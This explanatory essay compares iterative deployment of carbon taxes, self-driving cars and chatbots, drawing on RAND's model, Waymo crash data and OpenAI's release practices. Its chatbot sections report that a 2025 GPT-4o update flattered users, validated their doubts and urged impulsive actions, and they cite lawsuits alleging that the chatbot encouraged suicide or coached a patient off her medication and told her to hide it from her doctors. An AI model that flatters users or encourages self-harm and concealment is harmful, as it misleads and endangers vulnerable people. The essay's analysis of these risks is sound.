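Douenne and Fabre estimate that convincing people they would gain raises their likelihood of accepting the tax by 50 percentage points. Offering them the money has a much smaller effect. In one version of the proposal, only adults in the poorest fifth would receive a payment, worth €550 a year. Acceptance was 43 per cent among those who qualified and 36 per cent among those who did not. A rebate can win over only people who expect to receive it and believe it will exceed their extra costs. Canada's government was already paying rebates, and its charge still did not last.

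Douenne and Fabre recommend an information campaign, investment in alternatives such as public transport and insulation, and then a wider carbon price with a dividend. Their experiment gives little reason to expect much from the campaign. The investment looks more promising, because a new bus line makes it easier for people who now have to drive to adapt, and they can see it before the tax goes up.

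### Sweden's longer-lasting tax

Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991. The rate began at SEK 250 (€23) per tonne and had reached SEK 1,520 (€138) for natural gas and coal by 2026, about three times the level at which France stopped raising its tax. The revenue goes into the general budget and is not returned as an equal dividend. Statistics Sweden's *Environmental taxes 2024 and industry allocated environmental taxes 2023* shows that households and non-profit organisations pay 38 per cent of the carbon tax but produce 15 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, partly because much of industry pays for its emissions through the European Union's trading system.

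Sweden raised its carbon tax more slowly than France, by an average of about €3 a year over 35 years. The French rate rose by more than €9 a year between 2014 and 2018, and the government then planned to add over €10 every year. The Government of Sweden's *Sweden's carbon tax* argues that gradual steps gave households and firms time to adapt and made the increases easier to pass. Swedish governments also tended to cut other taxes when they raised this one, according to the International Energy Agency's summary, also titled *Sweden's carbon tax*. People see a tax cut in their ordinary pay or bills, so they may find it easier to believe in than a special rebate. One country's record cannot show which of these differences mattered most, and the claim about gradual steps comes from the government that runs the tax.

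Sweden has also had to relax its tax. In March 2026, with the Iran war pushing up oil prices and an election six months away, the government announced a temporary cut in fuel duty, according to The Straits Times' *Sweden proposes to cut fuel tax and reduce Iran war price impact* (2026). It had already cut the duty in 2024. In May it went further and proposed cutting the carbon tax on petrol and diesel by SEK 2.40 a litre from July to the end of November, according to KPMG's *Sweden* (2026).

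The Sweden Democrats, a right-wing party, wanted to extend the relief, but parliament's finance committee refused in October. Pump prices were therefore due to rise by about 3 kronor a litre on 1 December, as MojaNorwegia's *a litre of fuel in Sweden will cost 3 kronor more* (2026) reported. Because the cut had an end date from the start, its supporters had to win a new vote to keep it, whereas in France supporters of the carbon tax would have needed a new decision to restart the increases.

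## Putting imperfect self-driving cars on the road

Unlike a fuel tax, which takes a little money from almost everyone, a self-driving car that still makes mistakes will harm very few people, but it may kill them. Its supporters want it on the road anyway because human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States and because the software improves through experience in real traffic. This is a form of iterative deployment that risks lives, including those of people who never chose to get into the car.

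### RAND's case for early release

The best-known version of the argument comes from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a calculator for road deaths. The user enters assumptions about how much people will drive, how safe ordinary cars will become, how fast drivers will switch to self-driving cars, how safe those cars are at launch and how quickly they improve. From these inputs, none of which it predicts itself, the model calculates how many people would die each year with and without self-driving cars.

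Kalra and Groves used 500 sets of assumptions to compare three rules, which would let consumers use self-driving cars once they are 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. In a press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), RAND said that over 15 years the 10 per cent rule could save thousands more lives than waiting, and over 30 years possibly hundreds of thousands more. According to the full report, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), early release did better in "nearly all conditions" in the short term and in every condition in the long term.

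RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) includes scenarios for early and late deployment. In the early one, self-driving cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the late one, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years because buyers trust them more, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

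The initial 10 per cent safety improvement accounts for very little of the difference in lives saved between releasing self-driving cars early and waiting. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 5 per cent of miles and were 10 per cent safer, they would save about 185 of those lives a year. If they covered 80 per cent of miles and were 90 per cent safer, they would save more than 26,000. Early release saves more lives in the model because people start buying the cars sooner and because the cars improve with use.

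The case for early release depends most on the assumption that self-driving cars improve through wide use. Medical Xpress (2017) quotes Groves as saying that nearly perfect cars "may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment". If developers could make the cars just as safe, just as quickly, through testing alone, waiting would do much less harm. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could nearly match early release, but only if the cars improved rapidly without wide use, which they thought implausible.

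RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a robotics company developing self-driving vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car. RAND said neither he nor his employers had influenced the research. Anyone who doubts the model's inputs can change them and rerun it.

The cars in RAND's comparison are already safer than the average driver when they go on sale, so total deaths do not rise even in the first year unless the cars lead people to travel more. A car that is 10 per cent safer per mile stops saving lives if people drive about 11 per cent further because of it. Even if total deaths fall, some people whom a human driver would have avoided will die because a computer failed to detect them, and their families will know which car hit them.

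The model does not include public anger as an input, but Kalra said a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She concluded that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

### A car that starts out worse than a human driver

The harder case is a car that is more dangerous than a human driver at first and becomes safer only through use. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that someone who cares only about total deaths over the long run might accept extra deaths now to speed up the technology's development. In their view, the industry comes close to this position when it resists regulation by claiming a moral duty to reduce road deaths.

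Suppose human drivers in a region cause 100 deaths a year. A company could release its self-driving cars now, when they would raise annual deaths to 110, and improve them in use. Or it could test them for three years and release them when they would lower annual deaths to 90.

| Year | Release now | Wait three years | Release now, then a three-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
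| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| 6 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Total | 510 | 540 | 600 |

If the public accepts the first year's deaths, early release saves 30 lives compared with waiting. If anger over those deaths takes the cars off the road for three years, early release leads to 60 more deaths than waiting. The company should therefore release early only if the chance of a halt is below one in three, the point at which both choices lead to an expected 540 deaths.

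This assumes that the company that waits faces no backlash, which is too favourable to waiting, since people may also turn against a car that is better than average. If that car's first year on the road has a one in five chance of provoking a halt, which would send deaths back to 100 in the last two years, the expected toll from waiting rises to 550. Early release is then worthwhile as long as its own chance of a halt is below about 44 per cent.

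A halt is more likely because the extra deaths come before the benefits. At the end of the second year, early release has caused ten more deaths than waiting would have and has prevented none. The two policies' death tolls become equal only at the end of the third year. A minister who must defend the programme before then can justify the ten extra deaths only with a forecast. This is another case of time inconsistency, and it adds to the effect of any public reaction.

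### Uber and Cruise

In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was developing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Koopman and Widen point out that this death came much sooner than the fatality rate for human drivers would predict, which they put at about one death per 74 million miles in the United States. A single death cannot establish how dangerous Uber's cars were, but it does support Koopman and Widen's concern that companies in a hurry were adding to the risk on the roads.

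In 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked the victim into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car then dragged the victim, probably making the injuries worse. Cruise stopped running driverless cars that October. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, this crash and one involving another company were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes.

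So one crash can end a programme, as Kalra feared, even when a human driver caused the original collision. But neither crash halted the industry. Waymo, the largest operator, which began as Google's self-driving project, went from about 9 million driverless miles in 2023 to about 40 million in 2024, based on the crash counts and rates that Teoh and colleagues report. In the invented example, a halt at one company causes fewer extra deaths if a rival keeps driving and learning. The halt can still waste what the closed company had learned, and it gives each company a reason to fear its competitors' recklessness as well as its own.

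It is harder to say whether the public shut down an unusually dangerous operator. Cruise did not publish the mileage researchers would need to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and his colleagues judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 9 of Cruise's 41 more serious driverless crashes, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. Those numbers are too small to show much of a difference.

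### How safe people want the cars to be

Groves warned in 2017 that society might tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from people. A 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which Koopman and Widen cite, found that people might tolerate a self-driving car four to five times as safe as a human driver, but that broad acceptance would require one a hundred times as safe.

A car that meets RAND's 10 per cent threshold is only 1.1 times as safe as a human driver, far below what people said they would tolerate. A car that is 75 per cent safer is four times as safe, which just reaches the tolerable range. The "nearly perfect" car, which is 90 per cent safer, is ten times as safe but would still fall well short of broad acceptance. If the findings hold for the United States, the policy that saves the most lives in RAND's model is also the one most likely to lose public support before it has saved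 many.

A single safety multiple doesn't capture everything people object to. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent but causes every remaining one by rolling through stop signs, and another that halves all road deaths but kills only children getting on or off school buses. Both fleets would save lives but cause outrage, because people would see a pattern that the maker could have fixed. A company could therefore lower the chance of a backlash by repairing obvious, repeated faults first, even if a rarer fault causes as many deaths.

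Self-driving cars can also fail together. A bad software update or a power cut that disables traffic lights might confuse hundreds of them on the same afternoon. Human drivers make more mistakes in total, but they do not all start making the same mistake at once.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, than human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

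Teoh and his colleagues checked an earlier part of this record, about 50 million miles to the end of 2024. At the time, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact with a driverless car, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

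Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so part of the reduction in injuries came from having fewer people to hurt rather than from better driving.

The size of the advantage also depends on the human drivers chosen for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and his colleagues at the IIHS put the figure at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an allowance for unreported injury crashes, but this raises the rate by only about half. Most of the gap probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars operate, while the IIHS team averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's method seems fairer in principle, though it relies on more adjustments. Even compared with the lower figure, Waymo had about three-quarters fewer injury crashes in San Francisco.

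A more serious objection is that Waymo's cars are new and full of expensive sensors, while the average human drives an older car. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that the comparison mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Koopman and Widen describe how this could mislead people, since good brakes might make a fleet safer than average even though the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car.

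Insurance claims are one way to test this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the latest cars with modern driver-assistance features. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re did the work with Waymo, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

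Waymo's figures for different kinds of injury crash show where its cars do best.

| Type of crash with an injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes have fallen less than other types, mostly because other drivers keep running into Waymos. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

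When Waymo's cars did contribute to crashes, they were usually being too cautious. In October 2025 a routing error sent one onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. A person who had taken the wrong ramp would probably have driven on to the next exit. Two minutes after the car stopped, an SUV pulled out to pass it and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

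### What nobody can yet say about deaths

RAND's argument is about deaths, for which there is much less evidence. Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Teoh and his colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers on similar roads were involved in a fatal crash only about once every 45 million miles, so having no deaths over that distance was not remarkable.

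Waymo has had at least two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, compared with about six expected at the human rate. In San Francisco, an empty Waymo was among at least five vehicles in a collision that killed one person. In Arizona in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after a passing car hit him and drove off, according to *Data*, an article on a Tucson news site. A third death, of a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026, is not included in this count. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three.

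Two deaths when six would be expected is encouraging, but drivers no safer than average would have two or fewer about one time in sixteen by luck. The large fall in serious injuries makes luck a less likely explanation, but it does not show how much deaths have fallen.

The 10 per cent rule is hard to apply because showing that a car causes 10 per cent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would take roughly 17 billion miles of driving, assuming the same rate of fatal crashes for human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, had already concluded that developers would need to drive hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate reliability, and that test fleets could not do this before release. A regulator could not have confirmed that a car met RAND's lowest threshold for deaths until long after the car was on sale. It would have to rely on less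 serious crashes, which are common enough to measure, and hope that deaths follow the same pattern.

Waymo's history also casts doubt on the choice that RAND posed, because very safe cars did not require mass use, at least in cities without snow and mostly away from freeways. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd found that Google's self-driving cars, which still had trained safety drivers behind the wheel, had a crash rate 64 per cent below that of human drivers. Waymo then removed the drivers one city at a time. It now has about 4,000 cars, and its driverless miles to date total less than 0.01 per cent of the miles Americans drive in a year. It passed the 75 per cent threshold for injuries with this small fleet, without selling any self-driving cars to the public.

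Kalra and Groves could fairly reply that progress took years, that most of the country still has no such cars, and that more than 35,000 Americans died in crashes every year in the meantime. Each new climate and type of road may also need its own period of learning. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in the places Waymo goes next, or for other companies.

### The people who did not agree to it

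Pedestrians and other drivers never agreed to share the road with driverless cars. Matthew Raifman, who studies self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that in California "we are taking on a lot of that trial and error". Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, as it put more cars on the road. More than 80 per cent of this year's crashes caused no apparent injury.

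The usual reply is that pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones. If a computer drives more safely, replacing a human driver with it lowers a risk that pedestrians already bear, and refusing it on their behalf would leave them less safe.

The reply works for RAND's cars only if they are safer for pedestrians in particular. Total deaths can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of self-driving cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. These cars would save 900 lives on balance, but pedestrians would have good reason to complain. A European Commission report on the ethics of automated vehicles recommended that no category of road user should face more risk, even if the total risk falls.

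Waymo's own data suggest that its cars do not protect passengers by putting other people at greater risk, since injury crashes have fallen by 93 per cent for pedestrians and 86 per cent for cyclists. The IIHS study could not confirm this because it included only one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's crash rate for cyclists in that study was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but with so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 per cent lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's data deserve more weight because the sample is larger, but the company also has the most to gain from them.

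The reply fails completely for a car that starts out worse than a human driver. In the invented example, people on the road in the first year face a 10 per cent higher risk of death so that others will be safer from the third year onwards. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. The deaths are a side effect of the company gaining the experience it needs, but that is little comfort to someone who would have been safe with human drivers. Pointing out that human drivers are dangerous too doesn't help either, because the company has made the street more dangerous than they did.

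Robotaxis also differ from ordinary cars in who benefits. Most people who walk also drive or ride in cars, so they impose on others roughly the kind of risk they accept. But a pedestrian who never uses a robotaxi bears the risk of the company's experiment and gets nothing from it until the streets become safer. It is therefore more important that the early robotaxis are at least as safe for pedestrians as the drivers they replace.

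### Resistance in 2026

Some of America's largest cities are still reluctant to let Waymo operate, according to Infobae. Their officials cite disrupted traffic and the loss of driving jobs, and better crash figures will not resolve those concerns. In both RAND's model and the invented example, people oppose the cars because of deaths, but a city may keep them out because they block streets or because officials fear losing taxi drivers' votes.

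Individual injuries still attract far more attention than average crash rates. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 87 fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers would have, but nobody can identify the people who were spared.

Investigating a single crash is still reasonable, because the case for early release depends on developers finding and fixing faults. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no Waymo crashes connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. Acting before anyone is hurt costs a company some revenue but spares it the kind of crash that closed Uber's and Cruise's programmes.

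Outsiders have trouble telling whether other companies are as careful. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and without miles nobody can calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which is why the IIHS team could compare only Waymo with human drivers. David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and his colleagues want companies to report miles every month for each location, separating driverless trips from supervised ones. Amazon's Zoox and Tesla are expanding their robotaxi services. Unless they publish comparable figures, the public would have to wait for crashes to learn whether these cars are as good as Waymo's or worse than human drivers.

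## Releasing chatbots to learn from their use

Chatbot failures are harder to count than self-driving car crashes, which usually leave physical damage and a police report. A chatbot produces only text, and any harm comes later, in the reader's life. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, nevertheless defends early release much as Kalra and Groves did for self-driving cars, arguing that the product improves through use. The history of one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, shows how far that argument holds.

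### OpenAI's argument

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers and researchers access to its models. About two years later it wrote that real-world deployment had taught it things about how people use and abuse them that it could not have learned otherwise. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) explains that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The company had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but did not think that testing could predict every way people would misuse it.

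OpenAI also argues, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that are generally smarter than humans. By releasing less powerful versions first, the company hopes to avoid giving society only one chance to get things right.

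Mistakes should also do less harm while the systems are weak. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this point at the TED conference on 11 April 2025. His interviewer, Chris Anderson, had asked about departures from the company's safety team and objected that a good record proves little when the technology's power is growing exponentially. Altman answered that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them and getting "feedback while the stakes are relatively low", according to The Singju Post's transcript.

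The case for learning from release assumes that AI improves gradually. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden jump to AGI, so it treated its early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant and at first withheld its GPT-2 language model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each offering lessons for the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress is less smooth, lessons from a weak system may not carry over to a strong one. OpenAI accepts that a future model could be too risky for general release, in which case it might limit access to trusted users.

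Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of using that post to rewrite its own history. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the post inclined OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Early signs of a fault are rarely incontrovertible, so a company that required such evidence would seldom delay a release.

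### A model of learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) works out when an early release is worth its expected harm. In his model, a regulator decides how many people may use an AI product in each of two periods. If everyone uses it, the product brings a benefit b per period. The regulator estimates a probability μ that it also does damage d, which is larger than b.

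Suppose the benefit is 10, the damage is 30 and the chance that the product is harmful is 40 per cent. The expected damage is 12, so a general release has an expected loss of 2 per period. A regulator that cannot learn more should keep the product off the market.

Gans then supposes that if a product is harmful and a share x of people adopt it in the first period, the regulator has a probability x of discovering the harm before the second. Releasing it to everyone therefore ensures that the regulator will know by then whether it is harmful. In the example, the regulator expects to lose 2 in the first period. There is then a 60 per cent chance that the product proves safe and brings 10 in the second period, and a 40 per cent chance that it proves harmful and the regulator withdraws it. On average the second period is worth 6, or 5.4 if the regulator gives later benefits nine-tenths of the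 weight of present ones. The release as a whole is worth 5.4 − 2 = 3.4.

In general, with δ as the discount factor, release pays if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

The formula in Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs he derives it from give a plus. With the figures above, the regulator should release the product if the chance of harm is below 49 per cent, but the threshold would be 33 per cent if the regulator could not learn from the release. Between 33 and 49 per cent, the regulator should release the product even though it expects more harm than good at first, because what it learns is worth more than the expected loss.

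That conclusion depends on the regulator being able to withdraw the product. If people cannot give it up after adopting it, a harmful product keeps doing damage, and a general release loses 3.8 over the two periods. Gans finds that a regulator with mild doubts might then allow limited use, to learn from it without committing everyone. At a 35 per cent chance of harm, for example, the best choice is to give roughly half of people access.

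The result also reverses if regulators can learn about harms without anyone using the product. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), whose work Gans was answering, assumed that regulators learn as time passes, which Gans calls lab learning. A regulator who can rely on lab learning should wait one period, avoid the expected loss of 2 and still gain the 5.4.

| How the regulator learns, and whether release is reversible | Release to everyone now | Wait one period |
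|---|---|---|
| Only from use; reversible | 3.4 | 0 |
| Only from use; irreversible | −3.8 | 0 |
| From laboratory tests that never miss; reversible | 3.4 | 5.4 |

Real tests miss some harmful products. In this example, waiting for laboratory tests is better than releasing if the tests would catch a harmful product more than about 72 per cent of the time. A general release can also fail to reveal harm. If it would expose a harmful product less than about 53 per cent of the time, the release has a negative expected value, because the regulator will too often conclude from a lack of reported harm that the product is safe.

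Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave similarly in tests and in the world. The tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond to the product. A new social media algorithm, for instance, might look harmless in a short trial and change people's behaviour only after everyone has it. A chatbot is more like the algorithm. This similarity favours release, but it also means the harm may take a long time to appear afterwards.

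Gans's regulator counts everyone's gains and losses and withdraws a product once its harm is known. OpenAI itself made those decisions about GPT-4o, and it earned money from the product.

### The update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept adjusting its personality over the following year. On 24 April 2025, it began rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It said this behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

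The fault came from how OpenAI trained the model. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial-looking alone, had together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

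Before the launch, OpenAI ran the update through sets of test questions and gave it to a small number of users. The test results looked good and the users liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It launched the update because of the good test results and the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

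The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The release was reversible in Gans's sense, and OpenAI reversed it quickly. Reversing a release stops further harm, but it cannot undo harm to people who have already acted on the model's advice.

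Altman's description of the stakes as low fits the model's power, since GPT-4o could do little except talk, but it fits the size of the audience less well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A fault that seriously harmed one user in a million would harm 500 people in a week.

### Whether testing could have found the fault first

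OpenAI probably could have found the sycophancy before release. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so it knew what to look for. A simple test is to describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each side, and check whether it tells both people they are right. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and it did not need to release a faulty model to write them.

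OpenAI also had research to draw on. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, links to a study of emotional well-being among ChatGPT users and to a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab of chatbots' psychological and social effects. OpenAI acknowledged that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of how it decided on releases.

The small user trial was itself a way of learning from use. It failed because it measured whether people liked the model, and the fault made them like it more. A larger trial with the same measure would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Exposing a chatbot to real users helps only if the company tracks a measure that gets worse when the chatbot does harm.

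OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. It could not have learned this in a laboratory, which is a good argument for having released a chatbot to the public at all. But it does little to justify the April update, since OpenAI could have learned the same thing by studying how people used the version they already had.

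OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the metrics looked good. It would sometimes offer new versions first to volunteers for feedback, and it would announce even small updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and it added parental controls in September 2025. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but OpenAI's announcements include no measurements of how well they work.

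### The lawsuits

OpenAI has admitted that it should not have launched the April update. Families have gone to court over the separate question of whether GPT-4o contributed to anyone's death.

In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of the product.

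Whatever its legal merits, that defence fits badly with the case for iterative deployment. OpenAI says that it must release its systems because it cannot foresee how people will use them. A company that reasons this way expects some unforeseen uses to be harmful, even if it cannot say which. OpenAI also expected questions about suicide, since it says that it tests its models' answers to them before release.

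By November 2025 families had filed four wrongful-death claims, one of which called ChatGPT "defective and inherently dangerous". Another suit concerns a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT deepened his mental health crisis and failed to direct him to professional help. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported that a mother sued in June 2026, alleging that the chatbot's design had led to her daughter's suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits on 16 October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

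Some of these claims concern events well outside the few days of the April update. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, more than nine months after the rollback. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to come off her medication, which no doctor had approved, and urged her to keep it from her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If the allegations are true, a dangerous amount of sycophancy remained after the rollback removed the most obvious kind.

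Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Its complaint includes claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance. It also alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety evaluation to one week to launch before Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as*. This allegation is unproven, but if true, it would considerably weaken OpenAI's argument, because a company that cuts testing short to beat a rival has not learned all it can before release.

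OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court in July. In September, a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state and from developing any new models without independent safeguards and approval. The request was still pending in late October, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

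In the motion, the state uses the company's candour against it, writing that "Defendants admit that they provide a service without fully knowing how it works" (quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). A developer that releases products to learn about them has to make a similar admission, which becomes more damaging once people have died.

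Families of victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued OpenAI, because the accused gunman had used ChatGPT. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argued that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Gans's regulator counts all the damage a product does, but a company has a financial reason to count only the damage it may have to pay for. If courts decide that product liability does not cover chatbots, OpenAI will have less reason to delay a release whose safety is in doubt.

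An early November 2026 Hindustan Times overview of the litigation reports allegations and denials, but no court finding that ChatGPT caused a death. The allegations vary in strength. In the newest case the overview describes, a man says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had dropped the charges against her in April for lack of evidence.

Even a well-documented conversation may not establish what caused a death. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair, and among 500 million users, some would have died by suicide in any week whatever software they used. Because a chat log only records what the model wrote to one person, it cannot show how many people the model harmed or helped.

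### Harms that build up over many conversations

Most tests of chatbots judge one answer at a time. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that such tests can miss harm that develops over weeks or months. They describe someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same story and learn which explanations the person accepts, until the person finds other views harder to consider.

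Li and his colleagues cite research on social media. One study found that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. Another found that social media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some adolescents and worse in others, so an average could hide those who felt worse. They suggest that a chatbot may create a tighter feedback loop than a social media feed does. A feed selects from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new reply to a person's latest objection and, with memory switched on, use what it learns in the next session.

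OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT's memory when the April fault appeared. Altman said at TED that the feature would "get to know you over the course of your lifetime", according to The Singju Post's transcript. OpenAI later reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Li and his colleagues present an argument and did not measure any harm themselves. They acknowledge that the comparison with social media identifies things to investigate but does not prove that long-term use of AI is harmful. Repeated use can also do good, and they cite studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions.

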